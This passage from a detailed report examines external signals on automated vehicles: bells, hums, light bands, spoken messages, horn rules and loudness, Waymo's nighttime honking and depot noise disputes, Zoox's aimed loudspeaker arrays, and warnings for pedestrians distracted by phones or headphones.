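The light began to pulse when the car was 60 m away, about a second before it braked. The drone's pitch follows the car's speed, so it could not fall until the car slowed down, presumably about a second after the light began to pulse. Dey and colleagues nevertheless write that all the signals conveyed the same information at the same time. If the drone did lag behind the light, the delay made no measurable difference.

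### The car that slowed but did not stop

A signal should be most useful when a car's intent is ambiguous, as it was when the car slowed to 20 km/h. Without a signal, people's willingness to cross fell as the car approached, rose again when it slowed, and dropped abruptly once they realised it was not stopping. With a signal, willingness stayed lower from about five seconds before the car reached them, so the signals seem to have partly prevented the mistaken expectation that it would stop.

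The evidence for this is weaker than for yielding cars, however. Signals had a reliable effect overall, but among individual versions, only the car with all three signals differed reliably from the car with none. For the car that stayed at 50 km/h, signals made no reliable difference, presumably because people could see that it was going too fast.

Unlike an ordinary motor sound, the drone stayed at its higher pitch when the car slowed without yielding. If its pitch had followed the car's speed, the lowest note would have fallen to 43 × 1.6, or about 69 Hz. That fall would have been more than half the drop for a car that stops, and it could well have encouraged people to cross. The designers therefore had to separate pitch from speed to convey intent.

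The same method would be awkward on a real electric car, because the UN rule requires at least one tone to follow the vehicle's speed below 20 km/h. A car slowing without yielding would have to play a falling tone while the drone held its pitch, and pedestrians would have to know which of the two to listen to.

Even a single hum confused eight of the 29 participants, who were unsure whether its change in pitch meant that the car was yielding or was just the Doppler effect of its approach. This effect also makes a siren drop in pitch as it goes past. At 50 km/h it raises the pitch of an approaching car by only about 4%, whereas the hum at that speed was two and a half times its resting pitch. The difference is large, but someone at the kerb may not recognise it without knowing the resting pitch.

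The bell avoids this problem because it is either ringing or not. Silence is also a sensible default because it means "don't cross". If the speaker breaks or a passing lorry drowns out the bell, pedestrians may wait longer than necessary, but they aren't encouraged to step into the road. However, silence takes a while to interpret. The bell rang about every 1.3 seconds, so someone who had just started listening would have to wait that long to be sure it wasn't ringing. A car at 50 km/h covers more than 18 m in that time.

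### More than one signal at once

Participants ranked the bell first on average, then the light, then the drone, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = .073). They disagreed about which sounds were pleasant and which were irritating. People described the bell as friendly and charming, but it reminded one participant of a level crossing, and others felt it was rushing them across or telling them to get out of the way. Some thought the drone was intuitive because it resembled a motor, while others called it ominous or depressing.

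Eleven people said that a combination of signals was reassuring, because they could still see the light if they missed the bell and because the second signal confirmed the first. According to Dey and colleagues, most people liked the light paired with one of the sounds, but many disliked the combination once the other sound was added. Fourteen participants found all three signals together unpleasant, calling them chaotic, tiring or too much information, and only three said they liked them.

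About half the participants (15) said they had concentrated on one signal and ignored the others. This probably explains why combinations did no better than single signals, since a light doesn't help someone who is waiting for the bell and has stopped looking at the light. One participant said they did not watch the light once they heard a sound. Ignoring the light may be harmless in a video, but on a street the light would also have shown which car the sound came from.

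People were no less willing to cross in front of the yielding car when it used the combinations, even if they disliked them. So a manufacturer could probably add a sound for people who cannot see the light, and the signal would still work as well for everyone else. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and annoyance matters more to people who hear a bell outside their window every day.

*Evaluating the Need for Additional Noise in Autonomous Electric Vehicles* (Sun, 2024), a Delft master's thesis, used a virtual reality experiment with cyclists to compare automated electric cars that had only a visual signal with ones that also had an alert sound. The 40 participants noticed the cars with the sound earlier, responded sooner and slowed down more smoothly. Afterwards, they said that the sound made them feel safer.

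This result seems to contradict the video experiment, but the tasks were different. A cyclist has to steer and look where they are going, so the car may not be the first thing they look at. The people in front of the screen had nothing else to watch. A sound is more likely to help someone notice a car than to help someone already watching it judge whether it will stop. Of Sun's 40 participants, 32 were men and all were between 23 and 49, so the result may not apply to older cyclists or to children.

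### Speech, music and bells

Speech can convey more than a bell, and people usually like it. Hudson and colleagues used either music or the words "safe to cross" to announce that a vehicle was yielding. Dey and colleagues report that the music was ineffective and that participants clearly preferred the words. Mahadevan and colleagues combined the phrases "I see you" and "cross" with visual signals and phone vibrations. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, these combinations made pedestrians more aware of the approaching vehicle than a single type of signal did.

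Deb and colleagues compared a spoken "safe to cross" with a horn and music. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that people preferred the spoken message to the other sounds. Dey and colleagues report, apparently from the same experiment, that visual signals had a much larger effect than any of these sounds on whether people were willing to start crossing. The two reports are compatible if the spoken message was the best of the sounds but influenced people less than the visual signals. However, Dey and colleagues also cite another study by Deb and colleagues, in which people generally preferred a loud sound to a loudspeaker announcing that it was safe.

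Speech only works for people who know the language, and busy traffic can distort it. It is also slow. "Safe to cross" takes about a second to say, and the listener cannot be sure of the message until the last word. A vehicle could make up that second by speaking before it brakes, but this carries the same risk as a light that comes on early.

Wording matters as much for a voice as for a display. "Safe to cross" has the same weakness as WALK, because other traffic may not be stopping. "I am stopping" avoids this problem and takes no longer to say. Unlike text, a spoken message can also be made longer without needing a wider screen.

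Music seems to be better at attracting attention than at showing what a vehicle will do. Florentine and colleagues found that it helped draw pedestrians' attention, but their participants tended to prefer lights for showing that a vehicle would yield. This is consistent with music's poor result in the study by Hudson and colleagues. A tune has no obvious connection with stopping, so people would have to learn what it means, and different companies would probably choose different tunes.

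Bells have the opposite problem, because people already associate them with several things. Trams and level crossings use bells as warnings. In an earlier experiment, Böckle and colleagues used a bell to indicate that an automated vehicle was about to start driving, whereas the bell in the video experiment meant that the car was yielding. If both kinds of vehicle were on the same street, a pedestrian who had learned that a bell means a car is yielding might step out in front of one that was about to move.

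### Sounds on shuttle buses

Pelikan and Jung tried a wider range of sounds on automated shuttle buses in real traffic. They used hums, jingles, bells, horns and human-like noises such as "ahem". Dey and colleagues report that these sounds could engage other road users effectively, and that different sounds had different connotations.

The "ahem" is a discrete sound with no literal message. People use it to request attention politely, and its meaning depends on the situation. Someone standing in front of a bus would probably take it as a request to move. If the bus was waiting for them to cross, the same sound could make them hold back, which is the opposite of what its designers wanted.

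Pelikan and Jung suggest that the timing of information matters more than whether it comes as light or sound. Timing also made a large difference in Munich. If all the signals in the video experiment came at nearly the same moment, timing would help explain those results too. For a sound, good timing may mean waiting until the pedestrian could plausibly be the person it is meant for.

### Why studies disagree about sound and light

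Merat and colleagues found that people preferred sounds to visual signals for announcing that a vehicle had detected them. Florentine and colleagues found a preference for lights when the message was that the vehicle was going to yield. These findings do not conflict, because the studies asked about different messages. A short sound can acknowledge someone, but yielding takes several seconds, and a light can stay on throughout without disturbing nearby residents.

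Some studies measured preferences and others measured behaviour. In the video experiment, nearly half the participants said they disliked the drone, which would have ruled it out in a survey of preferences, but it worked as well as the bell.

The labels "sound" and "light" are also too broad. Comparing a spoken "safe to cross" with an unexplained light band mostly compares words with a code, and words are easier to understand. If the sound is a tune and the visual signal is text or an arrow, the visual signal has the advantage. Dou and colleagues, for instance, combined a smile or an arrow with a human voice or a warning sound in virtual reality, and found that the visual part had more influence than the audio, especially when the audio was the warning sound. Ahn and colleagues, by contrast, found in a Wizard-of-Oz study that people processed sounds better than visual signals. Both teams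 favoured combining the two. The 12 pedestrians in a virtual reality study by He and colleagues also liked a combination best, a symbol with a human-like voice.

Dey and colleagues suggest that culture may partly explain why their European participants gained nothing from combined signals, since the earlier studies took place in China, Korea and North America. The different visual designs, which they also mention, seem a more likely explanation, along with the fact that they taught participants each signal beforehand. A voice can explain a pulsing band to someone who doesn't know what it means, but it only repeats the message to someone who does.

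Where people are looking probably matters most. A fair comparison of sound and light would have to include participants facing away from the car, on a street with other traffic, who had been told nothing about either signal. Under those conditions a light band would do badly. The bell might not do much better, since people who had not seen the car would hear ringing somewhere behind them and have to turn round to find out what it meant.

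## The horn, loudness and aimed sound

A bell or a light band suits a car that is stopping for someone waiting to cross. The horn, which almost every road user already recognizes, is for when the car may not be able to stop in time and someone is in its path or about to be.

People who hear a honk learn that somebody sees a problem, but not who should act or what they should do. A person in the middle of the road could stop, run or step back, and the right choice depends on where the car is going. Drivers also honk to complain, hurry people along and greet friends.

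*Method for Robotic Vehicle Communication with an External Environment* (Kentley-Klay, Levinson and Lind, 2025), a Zoox patent, describes another problem with horns. A horn spreads its sound widely, so other pedestrians and drivers may think somebody is honking at them, while the person in danger may think the honk came from a different vehicle and look the wrong way. The inventors had a product to justify, but their description fits the familiar experience of turning round at a honk meant for someone else.

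### When drivers may honk, and how loudly

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a UN treaty, allows drivers to sound a warning only to avoid an accident or, outside built-up areas, to alert another driver before overtaking them. California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to use the horn when reasonably necessary for safety and prohibits nearly every other use. The UK's Highway Code bans honking in built-up areas between 11.30 pm and 7 am, unless another road user poses a danger.

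An automated vehicle that follows these rules can't use its horn to signal that it is yielding or to greet a passenger. Its software also has to determine whether an accident is likely enough to justify honking, a judgment human drivers make by instinct and often badly.

California requires a horn to be audible from 200 feet (61 m) away in normal conditions, but not unreasonably loud or harsh. UN Regulation No 28 requires a car horn to produce at least roughly 90 dB(A) and no more than 112 dB(A), measured 7 m in front of the car. Even the minimum is far above the 56 dB(A) that an AVAS must reach at 20 km/h.

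### What a pedestrian and a resident hear

In the open, the level of a sound falls by about 6 dB each time the distance from its source doubles. More generally, if the level is L₀ at a distance r₀, the level at a distance r is

L = L₀ − 20 × log₁₀(r / r₀).

A horn that produces 100 dB(A) at 5 m, near the middle of the UN range, reaches a pedestrian 10 m away at 94 dB(A). The level is 88 dB(A) at 20 m and 82 dB(A) outside a resident's window 40 m away. Closing the window might reduce the level by 25 dB, leaving 57 dB(A) in the bedroom. The World Health Organization's 1999 noise guidelines recommend that single noises in a bedroom at night stay below about 45 dB(A).

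The horn would have to be 12 dB quieter to meet that recommendation, and the pedestrian would then hear 82 dB(A). That would still be enough on a street with 65 dB(A) of traffic noise, since a common rule is that danger signals should be about 15 dB above the background. Ordinary horns are louder than a pedestrian at 10 m needs, partly because they also have to reach drivers with their windows closed and music playing.

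But a car at 50 km/h covers 10 m in 0.7 seconds, so a warning at that distance is useful mainly when the car is moving slowly. A faster car would have to honk from perhaps 40 m away, and people living beside the road in between would hear the horn more loudly than the pedestrian would. Lowering the volume can't solve this, because the horn must still be audible to the pedestrian, who may be further away than the residents.

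On real streets, sound levels also fall more slowly with distance than under the 6 dB rule, because walls on both sides keep the sound from spreading out.

### Teaching a car to honk

Waymo's *Sounds of the self-driving car* (2016) describes how the company, then a project within Google, developed software to make its cars honk "like a patient, seasoned driver". A car would honk, for instance, if another driver began to swerve into its lane or back out of a blind driveway. All the specific situations in the post involve other drivers, although pedestrians would also hear the horn.

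The engineers expected false alarms, because a car facing the wrong way might be about to drive down the wrong side of the road or might just be making a three-point turn. At first, the software therefore played the horn only inside the car. Test drivers noted whether each honk was appropriate, and the engineers used these notes to refine the software before letting the horn sound outside.

The cars also learned two kinds of honk. If another vehicle was reversing slowly towards the car, it might give two short, quieter pips, while in an urgent situation it would give one loud, sustained honk. The quieter pips are a sensible answer to the loudness problem, since a warning to a slow vehicle a few metres away doesn't need to be 100 dB(A). Having two honks also makes the signal slightly less ambiguous, because people are likely to hear two pips as friendlier than a long blast.

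Listening to honks inside the car was a good way to find out whether they made sense to its driver, but it could not show what would happen when many of these cars were in one place.

### The car park in San Francisco

In 2024, Waymo kept some of its cars in a car park at 2nd and Harrison Streets in San Francisco, next to blocks of flats. On 28 July they began honking at each other, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. One neighbour told ABC7 Chicago about being woken at around 4 am (*San Francisco residents complain of late-night honking from Waymo driverless cars*, 2024). Another, Russell Pofsky, reported waking more often in two weeks than in the previous 20 years.

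Waymo cars honked at one another in car parks because of a feature meant to prevent low-speed collisions. A car would honk if another vehicle reversed towards it and got too close. Cars in a full car park often reverse towards one another, and Heise's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions among the parked cars.

Waymo changed the software, but the honking continued. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* reports that cars queueing outside the car park triggered more honking after the first fix. NewsNation reported that at least two updates had not solved the problem. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived nearby, livestreamed the car park and recorded honking at 4 am on a Saturday.

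Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, eventually joined the livestream to announce that all the cars had been updated and no longer honk when they are near each other. He said the company had wanted the cars to honk on public roads to avoid collisions, but had never intended them to do so while idling in the car park.

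In a narrow sense, the feature worked. A vehicle was reversing towards the car each time, and a human driver might have welcomed two short honks. But the reversing vehicle was another automated car, with its own sensors and no driver to hear the horn, and the people who did hear it were in bed. Most of the honks would probably have passed a test that considered each one separately, so the mistake was to ignore who would hear them.

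There is much less evidence on more recent practice. Road to Autonomy's *Field Report*, an undated newsletter, describes a Waymo ride from San Francisco's airport in which a driver who appeared to be going over 90 mph (145 km/h) cut in front of the car. The car honked, and its passengers mistook the horn for a guitar solo in their music. This suggests that Waymo's cars still honk at dangerous drivers, but one anecdote can't show how often they honk or how many of those honks are necessary.

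Zoox has changed the sound of its horn, which *Inside the secretive design studio of Amazon's robo-taxi company Zoox* (Mathews, 2024) compares to "a muted train whistle". A softer tone may be less unpleasant, but it loses some of the horn's main advantage, because a person who has never heard it may not realise that it comes from a car.

### Startle

A loud noise that begins abruptly makes people blink and tense their muscles before they can think. In the laboratory, researchers usually trigger this reflex with bursts of around 100 dB that reach full volume almost instantly. In the worked example, a pedestrian 10 m from the horn hears 94 dB(A), which is close to that level. Some startled people might freeze in the road for a moment instead of moving out of the car's way.

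The startle reflex depends on how quickly a sound builds up as well as how loud it gets, so a horn with a more gradual start would startle people less. The delay would be small. If the horn took a tenth of a second to reach full volume, a car at 50 km/h would travel 1.4 m in that time. Waymo's quieter pips would presumably startle people less too. However, laboratory volunteers are usually sitting down and expecting the noise, so their blinks are a poor guide to how someone in the middle of a road would react.

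### Annoyance

The online listening experiment in Delft found that the car sounds that best deterred people from crossing were generally also the most annoying. Participants heard each sound for a few seconds, but people living near a depot hear the same sounds every night. The longest record of how this repeated exposure affects people comes from reversing beepers.

A typical beeper on a lorry or digger produces a pure tone of about 1,000 Hz at 97 to 112 dB. People can hear it 60 m or more away, although the person it is meant to protect is a few metres behind the vehicle. Beepers are at or near the top of the complaints that road builders receive about construction noise.

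Some vehicles use bursts of hissing noise instead, which contain many pitches at once. Vaillancourt and colleagues (2013) compared the hiss with the pure tone behind heavy vehicles and in a laboratory. The tone's level rose and fell by up to 15 to 20 dB within short distances, so a worker could take a step and hear the alarm much less clearly. The level varies because sound reflected off the ground or a wall can cancel sound that arrives directly, and with a single pitch the cancellation is nearly complete in some spots. The hiss covered the area more evenly, and people could tell more easily where it came from. At low levels, people found the tone slightly easier to detect and slightly more urgent.

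A reversing vehicle's warning sound is less annoying to people at a distance if it covers the danger area evenly, because nobody has to turn it up to compensate for quiet spots.

Electric robotaxis have brought the same problem to residential streets. In Santa Monica, California, people who live beside two Waymo charging sites on Broadway have complained about beeps from reversing cars, as well as humming, flashing lights, traffic in the alley and workers talking at night. ABC7's *City of Santa Monica asking judge to declare 2 Waymo recharging stations* reports a sworn statement in which one mother said the beeping and other noise woke a five-year-old two to four nights a week.

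Palisades News' *Waymo Faces Escalating Tensions in Santa Monica Over Noise Complaints* points out that the law requires some of this noise. But the federal minimum for a reversing electric car is only about 48 dB(A), measured 2 m away. By the 6 dB rule, it would fall to 22 dB(A) at 40 m, quieter than most bedrooms. Either the cars were beeping well above the minimum, or the residents were much closer than 40 m, or the alley amplified the sound. Court papers quoted in Casuso's *Judge Halts Waymo's Overnight Operations* (2026) mention sounds that "echo off buildings along the alleys like a canyon".

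Santa Monica Daily Press' *Waymo charging station is driving complaints from neighbors* describes a compromise that residents proposed, in which the cars would turn down their reversing sound inside Waymo's own sites and keep it at normal volume in public. This would be easy to program because the cars track their location precisely. However, a quieter sound would be harder to justify to staff who walk behind the cars, and the volume could not go below the legal minimum.

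The dispute went to court, and on 27 July 2026 a judge barred Waymo from operating the sites between 11 pm and 6 am until the trial. The judge found that the company's efforts to reduce the noise, lights and traffic had not been enough. An appeal court temporarily suspended the order in August, but the City of Santa Monica stresses in *Court of Appeal temporarily stays Waymo injunction* (2026) that the judge's findings still stood. Hall (2026) reports in *Court Rules for Waymo in Santa Monica Legal Dispute* that the court extended the suspension in September to last for the whole appeal. Waymo could therefore work through the night again, although no court had yet decided whether the sites were a nuisance.

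The case covers much more than beeping, so it is weak evidence about any particular sound. It does show that a safety sound can hurt an operator's business, since losing the use of a depot for seven hours a night is a real commercial penalty. That gives companies a reason to consider people who hear their cars but will never cross in front of them.

### False alarms

People stop responding to alarms that are usually wrong. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested responses to alarms of varying reliability and found that people tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right.

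Most warnings from an automatic pedestrian horn would probably be false alarms, because so few people who might step into the road actually do. Suppose that one in every thousand pedestrians near the kerb is about to walk in front of the car, and that the software catches 99% of those people and wrongly honks at only 1% of the others. For every 1,000 pedestrians, the car would honk correctly about once and wrongly about ten times.

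The car could honk less by waiting until it was more certain, but a later warning leaves less time to react. Like a careful driver, it could also slow down first and honk only if the person kept going. Slowing down delays the car by a few seconds but doesn't disturb anyone.

This calculation counts only the person the car is honking at. A correct warning to one pedestrian is also a false alarm for everyone else who hears it, and on a busy pavement that could be 50 people. A sound that reached only the intended pedestrian could prevent these false alarms, which better software can't do.

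### How loudspeakers aim a sound

The idea of aiming a warning predates Zoox. Kentley-Klay and colleagues cite a 2006 Japanese patent document in which sensors detect a nearby person and determine where to direct an alarm. Their own patent describes an array of loudspeakers on the outside of an automated vehicle. It has a priority date of November 2015, and the European Patent Office granted it in June 2025.

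The vehicle's sensors first detect an object. Its software then classifies the object, for example as a cyclist, tracks its movement and predicts where it will go next. A runner in a cycle lane may be more likely than not to move into the road, while a runner on the pavement probably won't. The vehicle then checks whether its own planned path would lead to a collision or bring it unsafely close to the person. The patent gives about 61 cm as an example of an unsafe distance.

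The software then sets one or more threshold locations, and the alert sounds when the person reaches one. With three thresholds, the vehicle can use three sounds that convey a greater threat as the person gets closer. This is a more detailed version of Waymo's pips and long honk.

The vehicle also passes the person's direction to the array, as an angle from its own path. All the loudspeakers play the same sound, but each starts at a slightly different time, so that the waves arrive in step in the chosen direction and partly cancel elsewhere. If neighbouring loudspeakers are a distance d apart and the beam should point at an angle θ from straight ahead, each one has to start later than its neighbour by

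delay = d × sin θ / c,

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second. With loudspeakers 10 cm apart and a beam 30° to one side, the delay is 0.10 × 0.5 / 343, or about 0.15 milliseconds. No part of the array has to move. To point the beam somewhere else, the computer changes the delays.

The system has to keep re-aiming the beam because the angle to the pedestrian changes quickly as the car approaches. A pedestrian 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side of the car's path is about 9° off centre. If the car is doing 50 km/h, they will be 26° off centre one second later. A beam about 5° wide, initially centred on them, would miss them after roughly a third of a second if its direction relative to the car stayed the same.

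### Zoox's ping

Zoox's vehicle has loudspeakers of this kind at both ends. CleanTechnica's *Zoox Shows Off Its Battery-Electric Autonomous People Pod* reports that they can alert a distracted pedestrian with a ping it calls "more polite than a honk". Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and one of the inventors on the patent, made a stronger claim: "They will hear it and everybody else won't."

The article reports no measurements to support this, and both sources for the system come from the people who built it or from an interview with one of them. A simple independent test could use microphones on an ordinary street to record the ping at the target's head and at other people's, then ask bystanders what they heard. Until there are such results for Zoox's system, basic acoustics gives some idea of what is possible.

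### How narrow a beam can be

The width of a beam depends mainly on the pitch of the sound and the width of the array. Low notes have long waves, and an array can't aim waves that are about as long as the array. The table gives approximate beam widths for 16 loudspeakers spaced 10 cm apart, which would take up most of the front of a car. Each width is measured across the area where the sound is within 3 dB of its loudest.

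| Pitch | Length of one wave | Width of beam | Width 20 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 1.4 m | 45° | 16 m |
| 500 Hz | 69 cm | 22° | 8 m |
| 1,000 Hz | 34 cm | 11° | 4 m |
| 2,000 Hz | 17 cm | 5° | 2 m |

Ordinary car horns mostly sound notes between 340 and 500 Hz, so an aimed honk would cover 8 to 12 m of pavement at this distance, which might include everyone at a bus stop. At 2,000 Hz the beam would cover one person, or perhaps a couple walking together. This is a good reason for Zoox to use a ping, if the ping is high-pitched.

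People find it hard to tell where a single tone between about 1,500 and 3,000 Hz comes from, so a pedestrian might hear the ping clearly and still look the wrong way, as with a horn. A hiss with many pitches would be easier to locate, but its lower part would spread more widely. High notes can also create a second beam, as strong as the first, if the loudspeakers are too far apart. With a spacing of 10 cm and a beam aimed 30° to one side, this happens above about 2,300 Hz, and the second beam points almost sideways from the car in the other direction. Placing the loudspeakers closer together prevents this, but the array then needs more of them.

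Levinson's claim that nobody else will hear the sound is doubtful, because the array also produces weaker beams on either side of the main one. In a simple array, the strongest side beam is about 13 dB below the main beam. If the target hears 80 dB(A), which is 15 dB above the noise of a fairly busy street, a bystander at the same distance could hear up to 67 dB(A). The bystander might not notice this in traffic, but would at night. The patent also mentions shading, which means playing the outer loudspeakers more quietly. This weakens the side beams but widens the main one.

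The sound also continues past the pedestrian, because an array like this one controls direction far better than distance. Somebody 40 m away, in line with a target at 10 m, hears the ping only 12 dB more quietly. In the example that would be 68 dB(A), about the same level as for the bystander outside the beam. Aiming the sound would therefore help residents on either side of the pedestrian, but not one whose window is directly behind.

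Reflections make the result even less predictable. Suppose there is a shop window 5 m behind a pedestrian who is 10 m from the car. The echo travels 20 m to the pedestrian and arrives about 6 dB weaker than the direct sound. It also reaches people outside the beam. The pedestrian will usually hear the ping as coming from the car, because the ear gives most weight to the sound that arrives first. If a parked van blocks the direct path, though, the echo arrives first and the ping seems to come from the shop. This matters because the system needs to warn people who step out from behind vans. A single pitch can also cancel itself out in places, as it did behind the heavy vehicles, so a pedestrian in the middle of the beam could hear little.

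Aimed sound is still useful. A 13 dB reduction for most bystanders is large, and it is roughly what the resident in the earlier example needed. The beam is better described as a way to disturb fewer people than as a private message.

### Whether people want it

In the online survey in China, Germany and the United States, Wesseling also asked the 710 respondents to rate seven ways in which an automated vehicle could communicate. One was a directed sound beam. The others were a display, an LED bar, exaggerated tilting of the car's body, a smart assistant on a phone, lights built into the road, and augmented reality. Respondents watched a video of each one and read a short explanation.

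For warnings in dangerous situations, the display scored highest, with a mean of 4.83 out of 7. The sound beam was in the lowest group, with the LED bar, the assistant and the tilting car. This is surprising because warning is the one job where sound has an obvious advantage over a display. For trust, the sound beam averaged 3.78 and the display 5.06.

The Chinese respondents, by contrast, rated the sound beam about as highly for warnings as the display, the road lights and augmented reality, and these four had the top scores. They also gave higher scores in general than the Germans or Americans did, so comparisons within each country are more reliable than comparisons between them.

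The survey probably underrates aimed sound. The main advantage of aimed sound is that other people don't hear it, and respondents couldn't experience that through computer speakers. The videos showed a pedestrian crossing and two cars cooperating in traffic. Neither was an emergency, so respondents had to imagine the danger. They were also watching the screen, so a display was bound to look adequate.

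In the virtual reality study of displays, lights and sounds, Wesseling also found that sounds with a rising pitch helped people decide more efficiently in high-risk situations. Wesseling recommends that vehicles add sound to their visual signals only when a situation is urgent. That would mean fewer alarms, provided the vehicle can distinguish urgent situations from ordinary ones.

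## Alerting pedestrians who are distracted

A pedestrian who is typing a message while listening to music may not see an automated vehicle's light band or hear its horn, bell or aimed ping.

A Canadian meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier studies in which observers classed between 12% and 45% of pedestrians as distracted, according to MinnPost's *Some smartphone distractions are more dangerous for pedestrians than others* (2020). The observers assumed that people wearing headphones were listening to music, although some may have been on a call or hearing nothing. Texting was associated with more near misses, and more failures to look before crossing, than music or phone calls were, according to Road Safety Knowledge Centre's *Plight of the distracted pedestrian* (2020). The researchers acknowledged problems with the quality of the studies (BMJ's *Findings show higher rates of ‘near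 misses’ and failure to look* (2020)).

It is unclear how many pedestrians are hurt because they were distracted by phones or other devices. New York City DOT's *Distraction Shouldn't Be Deadly* found "little concrete evidence" that device use contributes significantly to pedestrian deaths and injuries. Crash reports seldom mention devices, though this may partly be because the police cannot easily tell what a pedestrian was doing with a phone just before a crash.

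### What each kind of distraction blocks

Pedestrians looking at a phone can miss a car's lights, its text display and its braking. Most look up now and then, so the danger depends on how long they go between glances. *Validity across four common street-crossing distraction indicators to predict pedestrian safety* (2024) compared four measures of distraction and found that, for phone use, the longest single spell of distraction best predicted near-crashes. Someone walking at 1.2 metres a second crosses a 3.5 m lane in about three seconds, so they can cross it without looking up while reading one long message.

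Headphones don't block a pedestrian's view, but they make the sound of a moving vehicle, bells, speech and sometimes even horns harder to hear. In a German test, people listening to music reacted 50% more slowly to sirens or horns, according to DEKRA's *Risks posed by headphones and earbuds*. Noise-cancelling headphones are worse because they are designed to remove outside sound.

Lichenstein, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Headphone use and pedestrian injury and death in the United States*, collected 116 cases from 2004 to 2011 in which a vehicle hit a pedestrian who had headphones. In 34 of them, a horn, siren or other alarm reportedly sounded first. These cases show that loud warnings can fail, but not how often, because they exclude pedestrians who heard a warning through their headphones and avoided being hit. Most of the cases also came from news reports, which favour deaths, and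 64 involved trains, which can't stop quickly.

Lichenstein and colleagues offer two explanations for crashes involving pedestrians who are listening to music. The music may mask the horn, or the pedestrian may hear it but not register it because their attention is elsewhere. A louder horn would help with the first problem but might do little about the second.

Pedestrians may be distracted even when their eyes and ears are free. *Phone messages affect the detection of approaching pedestrians* reports a virtual reality experiment in which working out the meaning of phone messages made participants worse at detecting people walking towards them, even though the participants were standing still. Conversation may be especially hard to interrupt. *Factors Influencing Pedestrian Smartphone Use* describes a field study in China in which light and sound prompts at crossings reduced phone use to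 28.1%, but had no significant effect on people talking on the phone.

| Condition | Signals it blocks | Signals that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on a phone | Lights, text, visible braking | Sounds, vibration, a message on the phone |
| Ears covered | Running sounds, bells, speech, sometimes horns | Lights, visible braking, vibration, a message on the phone |
| Mind elsewhere | None completely, but people easily miss subtle or unfamiliar ones | Sudden, familiar signals such as a horn |

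Pedestrians often type on their phones while wearing earphones. A car then has almost no reliable way to communicate with them, except perhaps through the phone itself.

### A light band and a phone task

In *Interaction Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Smartphone Distraction and External Communication*, Lanzer, Koniakowsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether a light band still helps people who are using a phone. They had 115 people walk across a virtual two-lane street. Driverless cars came from both directions at about 30 km/h, with gaps of around three seconds, too short to cross safely. After 28 seconds, a car from the left stopped for the participant, and the next car from the right was 14 seconds away.

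In half of the trials, the cars had a light band low on the front that showed moving yellow dots while a car was driving and flashed turquoise when it was stopping. Participants also had a task on a virtual phone in half of the trials. A new letter appeared every three seconds, and they had to press a button to indicate whether it matched the previous one. The researchers also varied whether three virtual pedestrians started to cross just before the car stopped. Each participant was told how the light band worked and practised with it before experiencing all eight combinations.

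The band made people cross faster, feel safer, and find the situation less critical and less demanding, but only when they did not have the phone task. The virtual pedestrians, by contrast, made people feel safer only during the phone task. Someone with little attention to spare may find it easier to follow other people than to interpret a light.

People still stepped into the road slightly sooner when the band was on, and the phone task did not reliably change this effect. But the estimated gain in the regression was only about 0.08 seconds, while the phone task delayed people by about 0.36 seconds.

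The gain could hardly have been large, because the researchers measured the delay from when the car had stopped, and by then anyone who looked up could see it was standing still. On the test track in Braunschweig, the pulsing light saved about a second because people set off while the van was still moving.

The phone users did look up. With the phone task and neither the band nor the group, they glanced at traffic about 10 times before crossing. Attentive people with the band but no group glanced about 19 times. When phone users met cars with the band, they spent a slightly larger share of their time looking at traffic and made more mistakes on the phone. So the band may have drawn their eyes without making the crossing any easier. (The eye-tracking results come from only 59 of the participants.)

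The experiment is good evidence that a light band is a poor way to invite someone using a phone to cross. It is weaker evidence about warnings, because participants knew before each trial that they would have to use the phone and cross safely, and the measured crossings all took place in front of a stopped car. Lanzer and colleagues also excluded six people who repeatedly crossed in one of the earlier, shorter gaps, which made the remaining trials comparable but removed people a warning system would need to work for.

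### Distraction without a phone

A more recent virtual reality experiment seems to contradict this result. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) put 40 people aged 21 to 30 in three roles: walking, riding a stationary bicycle, and driving with a steering wheel and pedals. In each role, an automated car yielded to them with either no signal or a cyan light band on all four sides. The researchers did not explain the band to the participants.

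They also tested three levels of what they called distraction. The simplest scenes had no other people, some had pedestrians standing nearby but out of the way, and in others someone crossed the participant's path. For participants on foot, that person was a cyclist.

| Rating, averaged over all roles and scenes | No signal | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
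| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |

The band improved all three ratings, and the improvement did not reliably depend on the level of distraction. However, nobody was using a phone. Watching a passing cyclist is part of crossing safely, and people doing it are already looking in roughly the right direction. The experiment therefore suggests that a light band can still reassure people on a busier street, but it does not show that the band can alert someone who isn't watching the street.

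The band's effects on behaviour were also mixed. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the band, while cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer. It made no reliable difference for pedestrians, but their average wait rose from 14.4 to 18.1 seconds when a cyclist crossed in front of them.

Colley and colleagues also measured how soon people first looked at the automated car. When someone was crossing their path, cyclists looked about 3.4 seconds sooner if the car had the band. For pedestrians, the same statistical model gives a difference of almost zero, so the band did not catch their attention any sooner.

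### A tram bell and a phone alert

Certad, Del Re and colleagues (2025) tested vehicle-to-pedestrian (V2P) warnings in *V2P Collision Warnings for Distracted Pedestrians*. In V2P communication, a vehicle sends a message directly to a device the pedestrian is carrying. This is well suited to trams, which cannot steer around anyone and need a long distance to stop.

The researchers ran the experiment on a campus walkway in Linz, Austria, that was 180 m long and 8 m wide. A small wheeled robot stood in for the tram and drove straight down the middle. Ten people zigzagged across its path while answering trivia questions on a phone. Each round had 12 possible crossings, and participants did one round with music in headphones and one without.

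When a participant entered a 2.6 m wide strip in front of the robot, an operator could trigger a warning. The warning was a message and alarm sound on the phone, a bell like those on Linz's trams from a loudspeaker on the robot, or both. Half of the crossings had no warning.

Certad and colleagues compared each person's walking speed before and after they entered the strip.

| Warning | Change in speed, no headphones | Change in speed, headphones |
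|---|---|---|
| None | +7% | +2% |
| Bell | +9% | −4% |
| Phone alert | +7% | +11% |
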